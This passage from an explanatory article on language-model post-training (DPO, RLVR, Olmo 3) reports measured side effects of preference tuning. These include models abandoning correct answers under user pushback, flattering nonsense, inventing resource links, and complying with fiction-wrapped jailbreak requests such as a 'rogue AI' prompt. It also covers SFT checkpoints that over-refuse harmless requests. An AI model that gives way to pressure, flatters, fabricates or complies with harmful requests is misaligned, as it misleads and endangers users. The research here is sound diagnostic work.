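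Simple copying can't be the whole explanation, since further SFT on the same chosen answers made the 7B model worse. The Instruct model also overtook its teacher. Qwen3 32B without written-out thinking, which is how it wrote Instruct's chosen answers, scores 84.3% on MATH, 23.4% on OMEGA and 28.4% on ZebraLogic. After DPO, the 32B Instruct model scored 86.6%, 33.3% and 51.1%. (Some of its chosen answers came from other models, and it had its earlier reasoning training to draw on.)

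**Test questions in the training data.** The Olmo team removed a training example from any of the three post-training stages if it contained at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences. This filter misses paraphrased questions. Test questions in the pretraining data would help the SFT checkpoint too, so they would inflate the measured gain from DPO only if DPO led the model to use memorised solutions that it wasn't using after SFT.

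The team tested for something similar by training its base model with random rewards, which can't teach any maths but can bring out memorised answers. Scores stayed flat or fell. That experiment used reinforcement learning. Hiss and colleagues ran a comparable check for DPO by training with random labels, and it also produced no gain.

**Chance.** Most of the gains in the table, and some of the losses, are several times larger than the variation between evaluations. IFEval scores fell after DPO in both Think models and in the development version of the 7B model, so that loss is probably real, though two tables in the Olmo 3 paper give different figures for the 32B model's drop (3.3 points and 1.4). MATH scores fell only in the 7B model. As with chat scores, the team picked its checkpoints partly by these tests, which will have inflated the results a little.

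### How far each stage moves the weights

If preference tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, one might expect it to change the model's parameters, or weights, much less than SFT does. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this on released checkpoints from Olmo 3 and three other model families. For each stage, the study compares the weights before and after and reports the size of the change as a fraction of the weights' overall size. It also asks how much that change matters for the model's next-token predictions, compared with a random change of the same size:

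$$\text{leverage} = \frac{\text{KL divergence caused by the update}}{\text{average KL divergence caused by random updates of the same size}}$$

Shiromani calculates both quantities with an approximation for small changes, on a fixed set of web, chat, maths and code texts. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Stage | Size of the change | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| A long stretch of pretraining | 37–38% | about 1 |
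| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | roughly 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

SFT moved the weights at least 150 times as far as DPO did, but DPO's much smaller changes had far more leverage. Distance alone explains part of this difference. In controlled runs on a small Qwen model, leverage fell as training moved further from its starting point, and when SFT and DPO had moved equally far, DPO's leverage was only two to four times as high. Leverage also depends on the training recipe. A plain version of DPO on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had about a fifth of the leverage of the released version, mostly because it lacked the Allen Institute's length-averaged loss and larger batches.

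For that OLMo 2 model, leverage and distance together imply that DPO changed the next-token predictions about four times as much as the RLVR stage after it, as measured by KL divergence. So the preference stage can change a model's behaviour a lot even when it hardly moves the weights. Leverage doesn't show whether the behaviour gets better, because it measures how much the outputs change, not how many problems the model solves. Small changes are compatible with the idea that DPO brings out existing abilities, but they don't prove it, because a small change early in a chain of reasoning could also let a model solve something it never could before.

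### How much of the gain comes from RLVR

Averaging the stage-by-stage changes over the ten maths, reasoning and coding tests that the Olmo team reports for all four models gives this division:

| | Gain from DPO (points) | Gain from RLVR (points) | RLVR's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 32B | 13.0 | 10.3 | 44% |
| Instruct 7B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 45% |
| Think 32B | 2.4 | 2.9 | 55% |
| Think 7B | 2.5 | 1.8 | 41% |

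In Olmo 3, RLVR accounts for roughly half of the improvement in reasoning after SFT, and for more on the hardest maths. It produced 70% of the 32B Instruct model's gain on AIME 2025 but only about a quarter on LiveCodeBench. These figures may slightly overstate DPO's share because DPO ran first, when the easiest gains were still available. In the experiment with different starting points, RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 after it.

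The share also depends on how long the RLVR stage lasts. The first release of the 32B Think model had 750 steps of RLVR and scored 72.5% on AIME 2025. Continuing to 2,300 steps raised this score to 78.1% and RLVR's share of the ten-test gain from 35% to 55%. Scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing time. Companies that make reinforcement learning the main part of post-training probably get well over half of their reasoning gains from it, but they don't publish the scores that would confirm this.

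## Unintended changes: sycophancy, safety, diversity and lost skills

The DPO stage that improved Olmo 3's chat and reasoning scores also made the 7B Instruct model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. This behavior, called *sycophantic agreement*, is one of several unintended changes. To undo these changes, developers need to know whether the preference pairs or the training loss caused them.

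### Giving way when a user objects

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy with a two-turn conversation. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user objects with one of 11 remarks, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model must then reply with a single letter. All 49 models in the study answered the 1,000 questions correctly at first, so any changed answer is wrong.

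After SFT, Olmo 3 7B Instruct changed its answer in 12.5% of these conversations. After DPO it did so in 31.6%, and RLVR left the rate about the same, at 33.0%.

These figures depend heavily on the wording of the objection. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already gave way 97.5% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 96.7%. DPO therefore made a model that already deferred to users give way more often under vaguer pressure. Some of the 11 remarks, such as "Try again", come close to an instruction to pick another letter, and the model has no chance to defend its answer, so part of the rise could be the model following instructions.

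The main parts of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data are 125,000 delta-learning pairs, from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 ranked. Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately, reversed the labels in the first, and ran SFT on the chosen answers from the full dataset:

| Training of the Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT checkpoint | Gives up a correct answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
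| DPO on the full data | 31.6 |
| DPO on the GPT-ranked pairs | 21.1 |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1 |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs, labels reversed | 0.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 |

The reversed run shows that the direction of the comparison matters, but it didn't produce a good model. The model's accuracy on all of MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to name an option within the test's 16-token limit. It still gave way 82% of the time when the user named a wrong option.

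### The models that wrote the pairs

Blank and colleagues gave the same test to the two models that generated the delta-learning pairs. Qwen3 32B changed its answer 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B did so 0.6% of the time. The trained model was therefore almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B, whose answers it had learned to prefer. Similarly, DPO on answers with three headings produced 81 headings.

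The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. If model C writes every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is, up to a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}$$

This reward is high for anything that C does much more often than R, even if C does it rarely. It also keeps favouring that behaviour after the trained model does it as often as C. But hardly any of the pairs involve a user who objects, so the model must somehow generalise from ordinary prompts to the test.

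Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training models on answers from 15 pairs of models, each pair from the same family. The log ratio of the paired models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the rates of the models trained on their answers.

Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the size of the models that wrote the preferred answers could be the cause, rather than their sycophancy. The OLMo 2 family helps to separate the two explanations because its 7B model is more sycophantic than its 32B model (46.4% against 27.1%). Preferring the 7B model's answers raised the trained model's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the 32B model's answers left it at 11.9%. This suggests that the writers' sycophancy matters more than their size. But preferring Llama 3B's answers to Llama 1B's raised the rate to 21.9%, although those two models are almost equally sycophantic, so the ratio of the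 writers' sycophancy rates can't fully explain the effect.

DPO doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO on its original data, which uses answers from many models. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu 3's prompts but had Qwen3 32B write all the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B all the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the rate to 27.0%. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the new answers probably caused the difference.

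Switching to another preference loss didn't help. Blank and colleagues trained on the full Olmo 3 data with KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO, and got rates from 32.4% to 44.5%. They did little tuning for each loss, so the ranking of the losses is unreliable. The model with the highest rate also failed to give a readable answer about half the time. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The habit thus seems to depend on who wrote the answers and on the contrast between them, but little on which preference loss is used.

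### Why filtering failed

On the surface, the Olmo 3 preference data discourage agreeing with false claims, so the pairs that cause sycophancy may be hard for a developer to find and delete. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting the model on a fact, and in those the chosen and rejected answers both comply. A language-model judge found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

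Blank and colleagues also tried two methods that use the model's internals. The first compares the model's activations before and after DPO to find the direction of change associated with sycophancy, then flags preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in that direction. Removing up to 60,000 flagged pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. The second method selects the pairs expected to do most to make the model yield to pressure. With the Olmo team's training settings, the top 25,000 had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs.

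The number of pairs mattered more than which ones they were. Random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave these rates:

| Pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer (%) | 12.5 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 33.0 |

The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. A better filter might still work, even though two methods failed. Stopping at 20,000 pairs is also unattractive, because Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

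In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Olmo 3 data and found that DPO changed its scores on a set of sycophancy benchmarks only slightly. This seems to contradict the previous result, but their SFT model already scored high, which left little room for a rise. The same thing happened in Blank and colleagues' test when the user named a wrong option. Both studies tested only a few kinds of sycophancy, so neither shows how much it changed overall.

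### Olmo 3's safety scores before and after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues report an average over six safety tests for each stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. Several of these tests use *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals, for instance by presenting a harmful request as role-play. Each cell gives the score after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and higher is better throughout:

| | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
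| Average of six tests | 89.5 / 89.9 / 87.6 | 92.1 / 88.9 / 89.5 |
| HarmBench: no harmful output | 87.7 / 94.3 / 94.9 | 90.5 / 93.9 / 96.0 |
| DoAnythingNow: refuses jailbreaks | 90.0 / 82.9 / 75.2 | 93.6 / 84.9 / 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak: refuses harmful requests | 80.9 / 72.5 / 69.1 | 83.5 / 51.5 / 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak: answers harmless requests | 88.1 / 96.4 / 98.0 | 86.9 / 99.6 / 98.8 |

The averages obscure most of the changes because they combine the two halves of WildJailbreak into one score. For the 7B model, that score was 84.5 both before and after DPO, even though the model refused fewer harmful requests and answered more harmless ones after DPO.

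Fewer refusals are partly an improvement. The SFT checkpoints refused about one in eight harmless requests, which would annoy users, and DPO nearly eliminated these refusals in the 32B model. But DPO also reduced that model's refusals of WildJailbreak's harmful requests from 83.5% to just over half. The 13-point gain on harmless requests doesn't seem to justify the 32-point loss on harmful ones.

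Qwen3 32B may be part of the cause. Without written-out reasoning, it refuses 25.7% of the same harmful requests, far fewer than the Olmo checkpoints did after SFT. The delta-learning pairs mark its answer as better regardless of the prompt, and about a tenth of the prompts in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data come from safety datasets.

The Think models don't show the same loss. Their average on the six tests, calculated the same way, rises from about 66 to 68 for the 7B model and stays almost the same for the 32B. They had much less to lose, since after SFT they refused fewer than a fifth of the DoAnythingNow jailbreaks.

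*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), however, found that DPO raised the share of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think versions of the 7B model. It tested the checkpoints on two other sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, with a Claude model as the judge. Between SFT and the end of training, the Instruct model's share of unsafe answers rose from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 4.8% to 9.8% on AILuminate. The finished model was still far safer than the base model, which gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench and 35.4% of AILuminate.

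### Tracing harmful compliance to particular pairs

In September 2026, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) described how Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had traced part of this problem to individual pairs in Ai2's data. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through the SFT checkpoint and looked for groups of features that were more active in the chosen answers. DPO should strengthen the concepts those features represent.

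The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed after DPO for features measured across the whole dataset, but only 58% for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt. Such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data, which makes their effects harder to detect.

One prediction was that the model would refuse less often. The preference pairs responsible often wrap a harmful request in fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work, describes a prompt in which a "rogue AI" in a world without ethics has to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, a model that had refused to describe an illegally modified handgun for a thriller tried to comply.

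The effect appeared in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Goodfire used the Tülu 3 data for the largest model, so a dataset can weaken refusals without increasing sycophancy. As before, the SFT checkpoints refused more requests than the preference-tuned models, both harmful and harmless.

The Goodfire team found that refusals fell on tests including HarmBench, whereas the Olmo team's HarmBench scores rose. The two teams may have measured different things. Goodfire counts refusals, while the Olmo team counts outputs that a classifier labels safe, so an answer can pass without refusing if it gives an attacker no useful help.

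The method also found changes that few people would have thought to test for:

- On sensitive topics, the model produced many more links to resources, nearly all of them invented.
- It began praising users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics.
- It became keener to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen answers wrote the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely declined.

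Goodfire sells a product based on these techniques, which gives it a reason to emphasise such surprises. But the Olmo data and checkpoints are public, so other researchers can check the claims.

### Opinions on contested topics

The evidence suggests that SFT is the main influence on a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They averaged these probabilities for each subject and called the result the model's value on that subject.

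SFT changed these averages quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 38 points more likely to give neutral answers. Most of the shift came in the first tenth of training. SFT on the synthetic Alpaca data barely changed neutrality and made supportive answers 15 points more likely.

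Bhatia and colleagues then ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback and reported minimal changes. DPO caused no shift larger than 13 points on the three subjects they tabulate, but "minimal" understates the effects of PPO and SimPO. On climate change, PPO made supportive answers 20 points more likely, and SimPO made them 27 points more likely. All three methods made the model less neutral on all three subjects.

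They attribute the generally smaller effect of preference tuning to standard datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same positions. When they used synthetic pairs with clearly different positions, preference tuning did change the model's opinions, and the size and direction of the change depended on the method. But similar answers don't always prevent unintended changes. The chosen and rejected answers in Olmo 3's data endorsed users' views about equally often, and sycophancy still rose.

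Preference tuning may have more influence on values connected with safety. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that these values became stronger in Olmo 3 7B Instruct during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74. These results agree with the fall in refusals and are further evidence that the preference pairs caused it.

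### Less varied answers

Preference tuning can also make a model give much the same answer every time. Researchers measure variety in several ways. They count how many distinct word sequences appear in a set of answers, or convert the answers into vectors and calculate how far apart they are. Another common measure is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options:

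$$H = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The choice of answers in the set also determines which kind of diversity is measured. Comparing several answers to one prompt shows whether the model repeats itself, and comparing single answers to many prompts shows whether it writes in the same style across prompts.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with PPO-based RLHF on Llama models. The RLHF models did better on prompts unlike those in training, but their answers to the same prompt varied much less. Answers to different prompts also became less varied, though less clearly.

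The training objective alone can cause such a loss of diversity, even with perfect labels. Suppose a model gives two answers equal probability, 60% of people prefer the first, and the labels reflect this accurately. Bradley–Terry then puts their rewards 0.41 apart. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by *e*^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, and gives the first answer 98% of the time. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.09. With β at 1, the split would be 60 to 40. DPO has the same optimum, so in theory replacing PPO with DPO doesn't remove the problem.

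More recently, Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO improved Olmo 3's pass@*k* results while lowering the model's entropy, which suggests that less variety doesn't always mean less ability. Many of the options a model drops may be alternative wordings or mistakes. The result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues', because a maths test can't show whether a model's stories or lists of ideas have lost something valuable. For those tasks, users may want ten different answers, and no single one is correct.

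### Skills outside the preference data

InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation were an early sign that preference tuning can damage skills absent from its prompts. Yuan studied this kind of damage in November 2026, in the experiment with company filings described earlier. The preference data had 549 training pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words and the rejected one a shortened version without its figures and dates. The other 171 contrasted correct and incorrect calls to software tools. Yuan ran the training eight times and tested three tasks with 160 questions each:

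| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three details from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Write a correct tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Reply with one of five fixed labels | 93.8 | 63.6 |

Part of the large drop came from invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", which followed the required style of capitals and underscores but weren't on the list. Invalid answers peaked at 20% partway through training and fell to 11% by the end. Over the same period, valid but wrong labels became more common, reaching 26%, so the model had also become worse at choosing the right label.

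A single run would have been misleading, because final accuracy on the label task ranged from 49% to 77% across eight runs with the same data and settings. Strict scoring would also have been misleading. Under it, the average extraction score fell to 62% partway through training, when the model began writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised the score to 99%.

Yuan suspects that pairs favouring long analysis interfered most with a task that requires only a label. This is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. Coverage in the preference data poorly predicted how well performance on a task held up. Tool calls appeared in the data and still got slightly worse, while extraction didn't appear and held up, although the extraction questions concerned many of the same filings. The training adjusted only 0.03% of the model's parameters, so full-scale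 DPO could behave differently.

Olmo 3 shows a milder loss of the same kind. After DPO, the Think models' scores on IFBench fell from 30.0% to 28.3% at 7 billion parameters and from 37% to 34.4% at 32 billion. RLVR then raised them to 41.6% and 68.1%. A later stage that trains a skill directly can therefore more than reverse the loss, but this helps little if the developer doesn't know which skill got worse.

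### What changing the pairs can repair

Changing the data has been the most effective way to reduce harmful compliance. In an experiment with OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire used a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activations, to flag preference pairs that encouraged the model to comply with requests it had previously refused. Removing these pairs before DPO reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

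Filtering has a natural limit, because it can stop the data from weakening refusals but can't strengthen them. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared it with *reward shaping*, which changes the loss:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. If the chosen answer complies with a harmful request, the correction accounts for part of that preference in advance, so training pushes the model less toward complying. A larger λ can make the model refuse more than it did after SFT. Across the four models, reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy.

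The narrower behaviours (invented links, physics flattery and questionable fan fiction) were harder to remove. The best repair for each reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing the fan-fiction pairs from the preference data didn't solve the fan-fiction problem, probably because the SFT data contained a much larger set of similar stories. DPO can amplify a behaviour the model learned during SFT, even after a developer has cleaned the preference data.

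Sycophancy needs a different fix, because deleting preference pairs did not reduce it, while replacing the answers in them reduced it a great deal. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose among answers from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3 did. For example, preferring Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 14B's gave a sycophancy rate of 15.8%, compared with 38.1% when the rejected answers came from the 0.6B model. Using a pool does not guarantee a low rate, since Olmo 3's GPT-ranked pairs also came from one and still raised the rate to 21.1%.

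Using closely matched models to write the two responses may also give up much of the quality gap that makes delta learning work, since Qwen3 32B and 14B are much closer in ability than 32B and 0.6B. Blank and colleagues found that their models' MMLU accuracy hardly differed between these two pairings, but they didn't test chat, maths or coding, so a developer can't tell how much of DPO's benefit would remain after this fix.
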